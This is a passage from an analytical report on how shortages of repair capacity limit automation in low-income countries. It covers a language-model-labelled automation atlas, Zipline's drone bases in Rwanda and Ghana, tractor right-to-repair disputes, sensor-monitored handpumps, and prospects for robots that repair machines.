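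The federation also publishes robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The world average in 2024 was 132. The federation's figures are 1,220 for South Korea, 449 for Germany, 307 for the United States, 166 for China and 62 for Mexico. Its announcement gives no figure for any African country. Density also understates the gap between rich and poor countries, because it counts only manufacturing workers and poor countries have few of them.

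A comparison of India and the United States gives only weak support for the idea that remote AI, which needs no mechanic, is spread much more evenly than robots. Americans held three times as many Claude conversations as Indians in total, or about 13 times as many per head. American factories installed 38,500 robots in 2025 and Indian ones about 10,500, which makes the American figure about 16 times as high per head. Income, wages and the kind of work people do must explain most of the gap in Claude use, and they could explain most of the similar gap in robots as well.

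### 18,797 tasks in 124 countries

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure what could be automated in each country. It uses 18,797 tasks from O\*NET, an American government database that describes jobs as lists of tasks. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged each task in each of 124 countries, producing about 2.3 million labels.

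The model gave each task a level from 0 to 3:

- 0: available technology offers no credible way to save labour
- 1: technology may help a worker but saves little labour
- 2: technology could take over a meaningful part of the task
- 3: technology could take over most of it

Levels 2 and 3 count as automatable. The instructions limited the model to ordinary workplaces in that country in about 2026, excluding research prototypes, pilot projects and leading firms. "Automatable" therefore means that a typical employer could automate the work now at a sensible cost, whether or not any employer has done so.

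By this measure, the share of tasks that can be automated ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. It is a little under 60% in most rich countries and averages about 15% in low-income countries. Garg and colleagues also compared each country's labels with the American ones. In low-income countries, 43.2% of tasks were automatable by the American standard but not by the local one, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. Forecasters who apply American scores to the whole world would therefore greatly overstate what firms in poor countries can automate today.

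The gap is widest in physical jobs:

| Share of tasks that are automatable | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 56% | 92% |
| Sales workers | 22% | 69% |
| Market farmers | 8% | 55% |
| Farm and forestry labourers | 6% | 50% |
| Metal and machinery trades | 8% | 59% |
| Building trades | 4% | 35% |

Each automatable task also has a label for the kind of technology that would do it. In low-income countries, software that follows fixed rules, such as a payroll program, would do more than half of the automatable tasks. Machines that do physical work account for only about 5%, compared with about 25% in high-income countries. Modern AI, meaning models that learn from data, is central to about 35% of automatable tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest. Ordinary office software that rich countries have had for decades could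 therefore do much of what a firm in Burundi could automate now.

The 5% and 25% are shares of automatable tasks, so the gap in physical automation is larger when measured as a share of all tasks. In low-income countries, 5% of 15% is less than 1% of all tasks. In high-income countries, 25% of about 56% is 14%, nearly twenty times as much.

But physical work accounts for only about 13 points, or a third, of rich countries' lead of about 41 percentage points. The other two-thirds comes from paperwork, planning, checking and similar work. Automating most of that doesn't require a mechanic, so slow repair cannot be holding it back.

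### Where the *Atlas* touches on repair

The model also wrote a short reason for each label. Garg and colleagues identified 20 ideas that recur in these reasons when a task is automatable in one country but not in another. When a task is labeled not automatable, the reasons often include paper records, unreliable internet or power, work that depends on local knowledge or trust, and a lack of automation products on the local market. For example, the model judged that a robot could heat-treat metal parts at a Belgian firm, but that the job would remain manual in the Democratic Republic of Congo because of the country's infrastructure.

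None of the 20 recurring ideas is about spare parts, mechanics or broken machines. Repair may matter less than people who work on African farming believe, or it may rarely have come up because the model had already ruled the machine out over cost or infrastructure. The reasons are a model's explanations, not interviews with firms, so they are weak evidence either way.

However, the model was instructed to ignore custom systems that a donor or vendor keeps running. That excludes a mine where the manufacturer's engineers maintain the driverless trucks and, presumably, a delivery-drone company that flies in its own technicians. The low figures for physical automation therefore describe what an ordinary firm could run with local help, and companies that bring their own support may do better.

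Machinery repair and installation is the least automatable manufacturing industry in the study, with 2% of its tasks automatable in low-income countries and 27% in high-income ones. If that is right, poor countries will still need human mechanics to repair their machines, at least with today's technology.

### Are the labels any good?

Garg and colleagues compared their labels with what firms and people do. They used a World Bank survey of how advanced firms' technology is in 12 countries, including Ghana, Kenya, Ethiopia and Burkina Faso. Labels made separately for each country predicted the results better than one fixed score per industry in 11 of the 12 countries, and cut the typical error by about 13%. In 19 of 23 European countries, adding the country-specific labels also improved predictions of how many firms use AI.

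The comparison with Claude use is weaker. If the model judged the tasks in each country well, people there should use Claude relatively more for the tasks the model marked as automatable. They do, but the link is very faint for single tasks (a standardised coefficient of about 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match) and modest for broad kinds of work (about 0.19).

The checks on the model's labels for physical work come almost entirely from places that already have robots. Across 23 European countries, the share of factory work that the model marked as open to physical automation had a correlation of 0.69 with the share of manufacturers using industrial robots. Its correlation with robot density across 19 countries was 0.48. These comparisons help little in judging the labels for Chad or Niger, which have few robots.

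The study's labels may be unreliable because a language model learns about poor countries from what people have written about them. If its training text often mentions paper records in Chad's offices and broken tractors in Ghana, the model may apply these descriptions to every task, whether or not they are true of the firm in question. One of the study's own tests is consistent with this concern. In the World Bank data, the country-specific labels improved predictions only because they captured broad differences between countries. Once Garg and colleagues removed the averages for each country, industry and type of work, the labels explained less than 0.1% of the remaining variation. The labels seem to reflect that Ethiopia is poorer than Poland, but they may contain little information about which Ethiopian industries are unusual.

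The exact levels are also uncertain. When a different model labelled the tasks without any country named, its labels matched the original ones 75% of the time on whether a task was automatable and 48% of the time on the exact level. The broad ranking of countries is probably sound, since it also fits the survey data, but a figure like 3.3% for South Sudan is better read as "very little".

### Most of the work is physical

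The list of tasks is American and has many entries for accountants and engineers but few for people who farm by hand, so a count of tasks is a weak guide to how most people in a poor country spend their day. The World Bank estimates that more than half of workers in low-income countries work in farming, compared with about 3% in high-income ones. Adding those who build, carry, cook, clean, drive and make things by hand probably brings the share of workers in low-income countries who do physical work to well over two-thirds.

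The repair argument therefore applies to little of what firms in poor countries could automate today, but to much of the work that people there do. Remote AI can reach a clerk in Accra or a nurse in Tamale through equipment that street repairers and phone companies already maintain. It can also advise a farmer on when to plant, but to plough the field with a machine, somebody has to bring it there and keep it running through the 45 days when the work can be done.

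## How do companies run advanced machines where few people can fix them?

Some advanced machines already run reliably in places where a broken tractor waits weeks for a part. Drones deliver blood in rural Rwanda, and phone masts stay on in districts without a reliable power grid. The companies that run them bring their own mechanics and parts, so they depend much less on local mechanics and suppliers.

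### Inside a drone base

Zipline, a Californian company, has delivered medical supplies by drone in Rwanda since 2016. ITU's *How medical delivery drones are improving lives in Rwanda* reprints a reporter's account of visiting its base at Muhanga in about 2019, when the base launched 20 to 30 flights a day. A catapult launches the drone, a small aeroplane, which flies itself to a hospital, drops a box of blood by parachute and returns to the base, where a wire strung between two towers catches it by the tail. Unless it crashes, the drone ends each day at the base, where its mechanics work.

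Drones at Muhanga often needed repairs, especially to the wings, so Zipline's engineers had built them from modules that snap together. The base had more than enough spares to assemble whole drones. A technician could take off a damaged wing, fit another, and mend the first one later.

Suppose a base has 25 drones, each drone damages a wing every 50 days, and repairing a wing takes 20 days. On average, the base has one wing damaged every two days and ten wings in repair. If it keeps ten spare wings, plus a few more for weeks with unusually heavy damage, almost no drones are grounded waiting for repairs. The base needs about half a spare wing per drone, while a company with a single drone would need at least one.

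Each drone also reports its position and condition over the mobile network, so staff can monitor it remotely. Zipline's *An Operator's Experience* (2026) lists a remote control centre and approval for one pilot to oversee 100 aircraft. The slides also describe Zipline as both manufacturer and maintenance organisation. In Sequoia Capital's *Inside Zipline's Autonomous System*, Zipline's chief executive says the drone accounts for only 15% of the whole system's complexity. In the first year, the company had to build its own systems for maintenance, stock and orders, and almost nothing worked.

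The government buys deliveries from Zipline, and the hospital never owns a drone. The company makes the aircraft in the United States, but Zipline (2025) says local employees fill every job at its African bases. By May 2026 the company had made more than 2.3 million deliveries worldwide, including in the United States and Japan, and was making about 3,000 a day.

### What the drones do for patients

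The best evidence from Rwanda is a 2022 study by Nisingizwe and colleagues of 12,733 blood orders between 2017 and 2019. An order took 50 minutes on average by drone, including packing, according to *Facilitators and barriers to blood and blood product accessibility and use*, a review of blood supply in Africa. A driver typically needed two hours. *Using unmanned aerial vehicles (drones) to improve access to blood* reports that the time saved ranged from 3 to 211 minutes across hospitals. Hospitals also let 67% fewer units of blood expire, probably because they could order what they needed instead of keeping their own stock. The study was a comparison over time, not a randomised trial.

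It is much less certain whether fewer patients died. *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services* reports a 51% fall in Rwandan hospital deaths from bleeding after childbirth, but treats the figure as unconfirmed because no peer-reviewed journal has published it. In Ghanaian Times' *Expand drone services to cut maternal deaths* (2026), Zipline's director in Ghana claimed a 56.4% fall in maternal deaths at the hospitals the company serves in the Ashanti region, but gave no figure for hospitals without drones.

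IDinsight's *Measuring Zipline's Impact on Health Access, Availability, and Supply Chain in Ghana* (2022) matched 107 health facilities served by Zipline's drones with 112 similar ones that were not. Vaccine shortages lasted 5.3 days at facilities without drones and 3.2 days less at those with them. Facilities with drones also went without medicines and tests for about 5 fewer days out of 45. However, staff in both groups referred patients elsewhere for lack of medicines about equally often. The study took place early on and included few of the remote facilities where drones should help most, so it may understate the benefit.

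Ospina-Fadul, Kremer and colleagues (2025) used a model to estimate the cost of delivering vaccines by drone in Ghana's Western North region. Immunization Economics' *Cost-effectiveness of centralized storage and drone delivery for immunization in Ghana* reports $41 and $58 for each year of healthy life saved, depending on whose costs are counted. That would be cheap by the usual standards of global health. But researchers at Zipline, the drone operator, led the study, and estimates like these depend heavily on how much of the drone base's cost the model assigns to vaccines.

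### The customer who stopped paying

Ghana had six Zipline bases with 20 to 30 drones each, according to Ghana News Agency's *Zipline marks milestone of 1.6m drone deliveries, strengthens health logistics in Ghana* (2025). Class FM's *Gov't reviewing operation terms with Zipline, not terminating contract* (2025) reports a December 2025 speech in which the health minister said the state owed $88,000 a month for each base, however little it used the service. That comes to about $35,000 to $53,000 a year per drone, while the tractor owner in Wa East takes in less than $8,000 a year. The fee also covers storage, packing and flying, so it is far more than the cost of repair alone, but it gives an idea of what a machine with full support can cost.

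The minister complained that only 12% of the work served hard-to-reach areas and 4% was for emergencies. With a flat fee, an extra delivery costs the government nothing, so health workers would probably use drones for routine supplies too. These figures weaken the case for paying so much for speed, but they do not show that the service was wasted.

Zipline suspended three of the six bases from 25 November 2025, although they had mechanics and parts, because the government owed it 175 million cedis (News Ghana, *Zipline Suspends Three Ghana Centres Over Unpaid Government Debt*). Launch Base Africa's *Zipline Chases US Scale With Fresh $200M* (2026) puts the debt at $16 million, about 30 months of the fees the minister described. GhanaWeb's *Zipline faces potential closure amid GH¢174 million debt crisis* (2025) describes it as overdue payments for 2025 alone, so either the bill included more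 than the flat fee or some of the debt was older. One of the suspended bases was in Western North, where drones had been such good value in the model.

Elsewhere Zipline is growing, partly with American public money. In November 2025 the US State Department agreed to pay up to $150 million towards building new bases in Africa, while African governments would pay up to $400 million in fees. The department releases the money only after a government commits to pay for the service. Rwanda came first, with a third long-range base that should expand its network to serve more than 11 million people and provide about 350 local jobs (TechAfrica News, *Rwanda Becomes Africa's First Country with Nationwide Zipline Health Drone Delivery*, 2026). In September 2026 Ivory Coast agreed to go from one base to ten over eight years (Whitehead, *Côte d'Ivoire Signs Eight-Year Zipline Expansion*, 2026). Zipline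 plans at least 20 new African bases within two years (allAfrica, *Zipline Hires Uber Executive to Lead Expansion Across Africa*, 2026).

The new contracts still rely on governments to pay, and Ghana's government had signed one too. The $1.5 billion Zipline raised from private investors in November is instead for a delivery network in the United States, according to The Rio Times' *Zipline Value Nearly Triples to US$21.5B* (2026).

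### Driverless trucks and phone masts

The mining company Rio Tinto has used driverless trucks since 2008 at its iron ore mines in the Pilbara, a hot and nearly empty part of Western Australia. Staff in Perth, about 1,500 km away, supervise them. The company says each driverless truck worked about 700 more hours in 2017 than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less per tonne. The trucks still need mechanics, whom the company flies in for a week or two at a time.

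It can afford this because the trucks carry valuable loads. At $100 a tonne, a 230-tonne load of ore sells for $23,000, about twice what the Wa East owner paid for his tractor, plough and sheller. Much of what the trucks move is waste rock, but losing a truck for a day still costs far more than flying in a mechanic. Australia is also a rich country with plenty of mechanics to fly in. The Syama gold mine in southern Mali is a harder test. Resolute, a smaller Australian company, introduced driverless trucks underground there. The mine has its own workshops, and much of its specialist help comes from the trucks' Swedish manufacturer, Sandvik.

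Phone masts are a closer match for African conditions, since many of them run on diesel generators. Specialist tower companies own the masts and rent space on them to phone networks. Their contracts set a minimum uptime, and the tower companies pay a penalty if they miss it. Helios Towers, which has more than 14,000 sites, mostly in Africa, has reported that its sites have power about 99.98% of the time, or about two minutes of downtime a week.

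That figure comes from the company and covers only power. Sensors on the site report fuel and battery levels, so a technician can often come before anything fails. When a generator does stop, batteries usually carry the load until the technician arrives. On average, about two phone networks share each Helios mast, and they all lose calls when it goes down.

The penalty also matters because it moves the cost of a slow repair onto the company that can speed it up. Ghana's tractor stations never managed to do this. A flat monthly fee, like the one in Ghana's drone contract, does it less well unless the fee falls when flights fail.

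### Ten machines or two hundred

An operator that sets up its own repair service must pay for a workshop before the first machine breaks. Suppose the workshop, its vehicle and its stock of parts cost $100,000 a year, and each technician costs $15,000. One technician can look after 25 machines, but the workshop needs at least two so that one can travel. Each machine also uses $1,000 of parts a year.

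| Yearly cost | 10 machines | 200 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop, vehicle and stock | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Technicians | $30,000 (2) | $120,000 (8) |
| Parts used | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $140,000 | $420,000 |
| Per machine | $14,000 | $2,100 |

If each machine earns $5,000 a year before repairs, the small fleet loses $9,000 per machine and the large one makes $2,900. On these invented figures, the base breaks even at 33 machines. Unlike a parts dealer, who has to wait for people to buy tractors, the company can bring in all the machines itself.

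If each machine earned $50,000, a base with ten would do well, so mines can support a handful of trucks almost anywhere, while farm robots would need large numbers close together. The machines also have to be near the base. Zipline's long-range drones serve places up to about 115 km away, which they can reach in little more than an hour, but a technician driving to tractors on bad roads could not visit many in a day.

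A company can get around a lack of local mechanics when the work is valuable, it has many machines around one base, and someone reliably pays. Ploughing for smallholders is low-value work, and payment is often unreliable. A large hire company might have many tractors around one base, but they would all be busy at the same time.

### What the base leaves behind

Such bases may teach people little that they can use elsewhere. Zipline's technicians learn to repair an aircraft that only Zipline flies, with parts that only Zipline supplies, so if their base closes, nobody else nearby will have such a drone to repair. The failed state farm at Ejura, by contrast, left behind mechanics who could work on anyone's tractor. Zipline's technicians presumably gain some general skills in electronics and careful record-keeping, but nobody seems to have tracked them to find out.

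Zipline's drone bases may help their neighbours in other ways. WeeTracker's *Zipline's African Drone Network Finds Gains Beyond Delivering Medical Supplies* describes a study in which households within two kilometres of a base in northern Ghana earned an extra $850 to $1,200 a year. Better-off people may have lived there already, or moved there afterwards, so the base may account for only part of the extra income.

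The customer also depends on the operator, as patients around Ghana's three closed bases found out. Remote services have the same weakness. In October 2026 the American company Akamai, which hosted the Ghana Health Service's digital platforms, reportedly suspended them over an unpaid bill of $64,510.95, according to Ghanaian Times' *Minority in parliament demands answers over shutdown* (2026). No machine had broken, so local technicians could not have fixed the problem. Ghanamma's *DHIMS2 Restored After Ministry Resolves Hosting Payment Delay* (2026) reported that the platforms were back by 7 November.

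### Locked tractors

A manufacturer can keep some of this control even over a machine it has sold. In a modern tractor, small computers manage the engine, the gearbox and the hydraulics. After some repairs, a technician has to run the manufacturer's software to clear a fault or register a new part with these computers. Until then, the tractor may not start or may run only at low power.

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and two states sued the tractor maker Deere, and three more states joined later. They argue that Deere gives the full version of its repair software only to its own dealers, so farmers have to pay dealers' prices and wait for their service. In June 2025 a federal judge rejected Deere's request to end the case early. In April 2026 Deere settled a separate class action by farmers for $99 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to make repair software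 available to them for ten years. That settlement did not end the FTC's case.

Colorado passed the first American right-to-repair law for farm machinery in 2023. It requires manufacturers to offer owners and independent workshops the parts, manuals and software that dealers get. Several other states have repair laws for phones and household electronics, but most leave out tractors. The European Union has required tractor makers to share repair information with independent workshops since the 2010s.

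Manufacturers reply that open access would let owners raise an engine's power beyond what its brakes and frame can take, or switch off its pollution controls. In 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that owners had removed the emission controls from more than half a million diesel pickups over about ten years. But a farmer can read a fault code without touching the emission controls, and in February 2026 the agency said that clean-air law does not stop farmers from repairing their own equipment. Deere has also said that fewer than 2% of repairs need a software update. Even if that is right, a tractor that needs one in ploughing season may stand idle until a dealer comes.

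Ghana's second-hand tractors have mostly been too old for software locks to matter, but newer models will reach the country as European farmers replace them. Neither Colorado's law nor the European rules require a manufacturer to help a workshop in Wa. If a part works only after the maker's software has authorized it, mechanics there can no longer reuse parts from broken-down tractors, even if an AI model on a phone can identify the failed part.

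## Can AI do the repair work itself?

After a machine breaks, somebody has to notice the fault and diagnose it, a technician and a part have to arrive, and the technician has to do the work. AI might shorten any of these steps, so its effect on uptime depends on which of them takes longest.

The tractor in the earlier example runs for 40 days between breakdowns, and each repair takes 20 days. Suppose those 20 days consist of 2 days of diagnosis, 3 days waiting for a mechanic, 14 days waiting for a part and 1 day of repair work. Detecting the fault takes no time because the driver notices it at once.

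| | Repair time | Uptime |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 20 days | 67% |
| AI removes the diagnosis and the wait for a mechanic | 15 days | 73% |
| A local stock cuts the wait for a part to 1 day | 7 days | 85% |
| Both | 2 days | 95% |

On these numbers, stocking spare parts raises uptime three times as much as the AI does. The AI adds 10 points of uptime where parts are already in stock, compared with 6 where they aren't. Software that diagnoses faults may therefore help most in places that already have parts, and could widen the gap between them and the rest.

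Good diagnosis can also shorten the wait for parts. A mechanic who orders the wrong part one time in four places an average of 1.33 orders per repair, so if the average wait is 14 days, each order takes 10.5 days. An AI that always named the right part would also save the remaining 3.5 days and bring uptime to 78% instead of 73%.

Real repairs may divide up very differently, and few studies time the steps separately.

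### What volunteers fixed with $50 of parts

A lot of hospital equipment is out of use for lack of quite basic skills. Malkin and Garst, in *An Evidence-Based Curriculum for Biomedical Technician's Assistants in Resource-Poor Settings*, describe a training course based on a study of such equipment. Between 2003 and 2008, about 100 engineering students, technicians and engineers volunteered at 60 hospitals in 11 countries, including 17 hospitals in Ghana. Each had a basic toolkit, internet access and at most $50 to spend on local parts. Expert engineers advised them online and sent scanned manuals. The volunteers got 1,821 of 2,529 medical devices (72%) back into use without imported parts.

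Many of the faults were simple. A quarter of the devices that the volunteers returned to use had worked all along and only needed to be installed, or staff needed to learn how to operate them. Another 14% needed a plug, a fuse, a battery or some other repair to the power supply. The researchers listed 107 skills that a person who could read and do fractions could learn in an hour or two each, and found that these covered 66% of the successful repairs.

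Their results suggest that an assistant with those skills could fix about 48% of a hospital's broken equipment, which is a lot for five weeks of classes. They reported 66%, but that is a share of only the devices that the volunteers managed to repair. The volunteers counted a device as repaired as soon as staff were using it again, so nobody knows how long the repairs lasted.

An AI model on a phone could plausibly do much of what the remote experts did, but it could not supply the tools, the $50 or a person to do the repair. Of the 60 hospitals, 38 had at most one technical employee.

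In the 2023 assessment by Wainaina and colleagues, by contrast, most hospital workshop staff named missing parts as the biggest barrier. Both findings can be right if technicians fix the easy faults first, since hospitals with workshops would then be left mostly with devices that need parts. A hospital that began using AI advice might clear the easy half of its backlog and then be held up by missing parts too. An engineer in MIT EECS's *“Biomedical lab in a box” empowers engineers in low- and middle-income countries* says that parts ordered in the United States can arrive in days, while orders to East Africa may take months.

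### Sensors in Rwandan handpumps

Reporting the fault can be the slow step in repairing a village handpump, because the people who find the pump dry may not know whom to tell. Nagel, Beach and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Cellular Instrumentation on Rural Handpumps to Improve Service Delivery*, put sensors into 181 handpumps in rural Rwanda to report over the mobile network whether each pump was working. For about seven months, they compared three ways of organising repairs, and only the "ambulance" team could see the sensor data.

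| | Pumps | Typical time to first repair attempt | Typical time to successful repair | Share of time working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair when somebody asks | 84 | 143 days | 152 days | 68% |
| Technicians on motorcycles visit every pump in turn | 50 | 40 days | 57 days | 73% |
| Ambulance: sensors and a dedicated repair team | 47 | 20 days | 21 days | 91% |

Where villagers had to ask for help, nearly all of the 152 days passed before anyone tried to fix the pump. In the hypothetical tractor repair, by contrast, most of the time was spent waiting for a part. But technicians may have delayed some visits until they had the parts, so the figures don't cleanly separate waiting for a technician from waiting for parts.

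The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the sensors. *Remote Monitoring of Handpump Functionality* (2018), a review from the Water Institute at the University of North Carolina, points out that only the ambulance group had a team that did nothing but repairs. The team that answered requests also installed new pumps. The groups worked in different districts, and the researchers did not assign the pumps fully at random. Evan Thomas, one of the trial's authors, has worked for SweetSense, which makes such sensors.

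Each sensor cost about $500, lasted two years and needed $115 of servicing a year, or roughly $365 a year per pump. Nagel and colleagues estimated that a working pump cost about the same per year under all three arrangements, because the pumps with sensors worked more of the time.

An earlier trial in Kyuso, Kenya, gives a better idea of what the sensor adds. *From Rights to Results* (Oxford University, 2014) reports that a professional repair service cut downtime tenfold in a year and left 98% of handpumps working. The average repair time fell from 27 days before the trial to just under four when villagers phoned in the fault, and to two when a sensor reported it. So the repair service with phone reports achieved about 23 of the 25 days saved. This trial did not assign pumps at random either.

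The same approach later solved the parts problem in Kwale, the Kenyan county where many villages had given up on their pumps. *The Impact of Rapid Handpump Repairs on Diarrhea Morbidity in Children* describes a service that began in 2014 with two mechanics and 200 pumps, all still in use. The mechanics had motorbikes, tools and enough spare parts to finish most repairs in one visit. A handpump has few wearing parts, and many of the county's pumps were the same make, so a motorbike can carry a useful stock of parts, though it could not carry one for tractors.

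Donors have since paid for more services of this kind. Uptime Global's *Strategy to 100 Million* (2026) says that its fund has paid rural water services more than $10 million since 2020, based on their results. This rewards companies for working pumps rather than for visits.

### Sensors on boreholes that nobody could afford to fix

Kenya then tried sensors in its dry north, on larger boreholes with motorised pumps. *Impact Evaluation of the Kenya Resilient Arid Lands Partnership for Integrated Development* (Dickinson and Patterson-Stein, 2021) compared boreholes in five counties where local officials could see the sensor data with similar boreholes in eight counties where they could not. Between 2018 and 2020, access to the data made no significant difference to how long the pumps ran in the dry months. The gain was less than an hour a day at most.

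Running time is an imperfect measure because an operator may switch off a working pump when the tank is full. However, the interviews support the same conclusion. Water managers liked the data but said they still lacked money for large repairs, spare parts and technical skills. Some could not open the dashboard because their office had no internet.

The next programme, in the same five counties, tried to supply what was missing. Between September 2023 and March 2025 it spent $2 million on sensors, tools, training and contracts with two private firms that stocked parts and did repairs. It aimed to fix every breakdown within four days. Millennium Water Alliance's *DRIP FUNDI Endline Evaluation* (2025) found that one of 41 repairs met that target. Another 26 took between 5 and 30 days, and 12 took more than two months. Uptime rose from 84.7% to 85.7%, against a goal of 90%.

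The delays came at nearly every step. In Isiolo county, repair teams said they usually heard of a breakdown only after 6 to 30 days, whether or not the borehole had a sensor. County rules made purchasing slow, private firms lacked the cash to stock enough parts, and some parts had to come from abroad. Often nobody knew which motor or pump a borehole contained until a crew pulled the equipment out of the ground, so an AI would have had no record to consult. Poor diagnosis sometimes led the firms to deliver the wrong part, and better software might have prevented some of those mistakes.

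A survey by the Millennium Water Alliance (2024) found that motors account for 40% of borehole failures in the region and submersible pumps for another 26%. These take longer to repair than other parts, and they cost so much that communities usually depend on local government or donors to replace them. In about two-thirds of breakdowns, then, the slow step is probably finding the money for an expensive part, and sensors can't speed that up.

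### What AI assistants do for technicians so far

American repair workers report that AI saves them little time. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* asks a sample of workers each quarter how much longer their work would have taken without generative AI. In April 2026, people in installation, maintenance and repair jobs reported saving about 1.5% of their working hours, or 36 minutes in a 40-hour week. The figure was 2.0% in October 2024 and has not grown since, although the models have improved a great deal. These figures include workers who never use AI, and people may misjudge the time they save.

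Repair workers spend much of their day handling machines and parts, which would limit the time that even perfect advice could save. American workers also have manuals and experienced colleagues to consult. But a roadside mechanic in Ghana who has worked only on Massey Ferguson tractors might gain much more from a model that knows other makes. No trial seems to have tested this yet.

Tests of AI repair advice give mixed results. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 991 Reddit questions about broken phones, computers and storage drives, with reference answers written by experienced technicians. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, but it still struggled with circuit board faults and sometimes recommended risky repair software before the user had backed up their data. On a safety scale from 0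 to 1, three of the six models scored below 0.25 for phone repair, where a wrong step can set a battery on fire. Answers in Bangla were usually worse than answers in English.

The test may understate what AI can do, because newer models presumably do better and each model got only one reply, whereas a mechanic could try something and ask again. But the scoring may have inflated the winner's result, because the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, is a smaller relative of it.

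The models did particularly badly on Face ID, the iPhone's face recognition. Rahman and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Apple controls the calibration tools and repair documents. A model can't provide information the manufacturer never published, so the software locks on newer tractors would hamper an AI assistant much as they hamper a mechanic.

Companies that sell assistants for technicians claim more. IBM's *AI speeds industrial maintenance troubleshooting* says that customers of the software firm Crazylog see about 25% less downtime during breakdowns, with 10 percentage points from faster diagnosis and 15 from better repairs, but it describes no comparison group. Even if the figure is right, it may not apply elsewhere, because industrial sites often keep their own spare parts. In the hypothetical tractor repair, diagnosis and work together take only 3 of the 20 days, so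 a tool that halved both would cut downtime by less than 8%. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that TRIMEDX, which services hospital equipment, has launched an assistant that searches more than 25 years of its device records. The announcement describes what the company hopes for but gives no results.

### Predicting the breakdown

Predicting faults could help more than diagnosing them, because an owner who knows a pump is failing can order a new one while the old one still runs. Suppose sensors on the tractor gave two weeks' warning of half its breakdowns, and those repairs then took one day each. The average repair would fall from 20 days to 10.5, and uptime would rise to 79%, even though parts would take just as long to arrive.

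The best-known estimate of what forecasting failures could achieve also comes from handpumps. In 2017 Daniel Wilson, Jeremy Coyle and Evan Thomas trained a model on sensor data from 42 pumps in western Kenya. They calculated from past data that forecasting failures could raise uptime from about 70% to over 99%, assuming a crew responded quickly to each forecast. The borehole programmes suggest that getting a crew to respond quickly is harder than forecasting the failure.

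Digital tractor hire companies such as Hello Tractor use simpler data. They fit a tracking device to each tractor, so the owner can see by phone where it is and how long it has worked, and they group farmers' bookings so that it travels less. In principle this helps with repair, because the owner can see when an oil change is due, and a lender who can see what the tractor earns may charge less to finance it. But tracking does not change a driver's reasons for skipping servicing.

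There is little evidence on whether it works. In August 2026 Hello Tractor recommended that governments measure uptime and repair times instead of counting tractors, but it published neither figure for the tractors on its own platform. Thomas Daum and colleagues studied services like Hello Tractor's in Nigeria and India in 2021. They found that tracking mainly helped owners supervise their drivers, and that many farmers still booked through an agent or by phone.

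### Robots that repair robots

So far, a person has always done the repair. Without that assumption the case for a stall gets much weaker.

A mechanic takes years to train, but a company can copy a robot's skill to every other robot overnight. Robots that could do a mechanic's work could arrive in a shipping container with their tools and repair tractors, pumps and one another. A lack of work outside the ploughing season keeps mechanics out of rural districts, but robots could do other jobs for the rest of the year. A company could then make up for a shortage of local repair services by shipping more robots.

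Such a fleet does not have to be very reliable. If each robot breaks down after T hours of running, and another robot needs w hours to repair it, the fleet spends w/T of its running time repairing itself. The field robots in the 2005 study failed every 6 to 20 hours. At 20 hours between failures, the fleet spends a tenth of its time on repairs if each takes 2 hours, and half if each takes 10. If each repair takes 20 hours, the fleet has no time for other work.

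Robots can already do some motions that repair requires. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Jianlan Luo, trained robot arms to press memory into a computer's motherboard and fit a timing belt round its pulleys. A person corrected the arms as they practised, and after a few hours on each job the arms succeeded almost every time. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid robot changing its own battery in about three minutes. That year, researchers at Columbia University built robots from motorised rods with magnetic ends. One robot picked up an extra rod and used it to move downhill about two-thirds faster.

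All of these involved clean, undamaged parts that engineers had chosen in advance. A tractor in a field has rusted bolts, a bent bracket and mud over everything, and the mechanic may not know what is wrong until he has taken half of it apart. The *Global Automation Atlas* likewise rated most machinery repair as more than ordinary firms can automate today, even in rich countries. But robots are improving fast, and they may be able to do a mechanic's work in ten or fifteen years.

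### What would still have to come from outside

A robot mechanic needs parts as much as a human one does, and 3D printing supplies some of them. In 2023 sailors on the American warship USS Bataan printed a metal plate for a broken air compressor instead of waiting for a delivery. Brackets, covers, levers and pipe fittings are good candidates for printing, and a printer with a stock of plastic or metal material can replace a shelf of them.

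Precision parts are much harder to make. The balls in a high-grade bearing are round to about a quarter of a thousandth of a millimetre, while metal printers typically work to about a tenth of a millimetre. The fuel pumps that fail so often in Ghana also need hardened surfaces that fit together to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. A workshop could machine and grind a printed part down to size, but it would then need those machines and somebody to maintain them. Chips come from factories that cost billions of dollars. RepRap, a 3D printer designed at the University of Bath in the 2000s to copy itself, could print roughly half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts, but people still had to buy the motors and electronics.

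If robots could make everything they need, industry might multiply very quickly, and repair would no longer matter much. Even if they couldn't make bearings and chips, those parts are small and light enough for a drone to carry. If the robots in a district shared a few standard motors, one small stock of spare parts could serve them all.

Cost is another obstacle. Many Kenyan communities lacked the money for borehole motors, and a robot would not make the motors cheaper. Labour is the cheap part of a repair in poor countries, where apprentices in roadside workshops work without a wage. If a robot mechanic cost $20,000 and lasted five years, it would cost $4,000 a year before its own repairs, more than the yearly surplus of the tractor owner in Wa East. It could pay for itself if it served dozens of owners and worked all year, or if it became much cheaper, but a trained person with a phone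 and a box of parts would probably remain the better option for some time.

The last obstacle is getting a robot to the machine safely. Roads may be impassable in the rains, and repair crews in parts of northern Kenya named insecurity and vandalism among the reasons for their delays. In such areas, a robot would need a guard if it were worth more than the pump it was sent to repair.

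## How far should this change forecasts of transformative AI?

Economists disagree so widely about AI's economic effects that repair can seem like a minor issue. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. For comparison, the World Bank (2026) expects global productivity to grow by about 0.8% a year this decade without a major technological shift.

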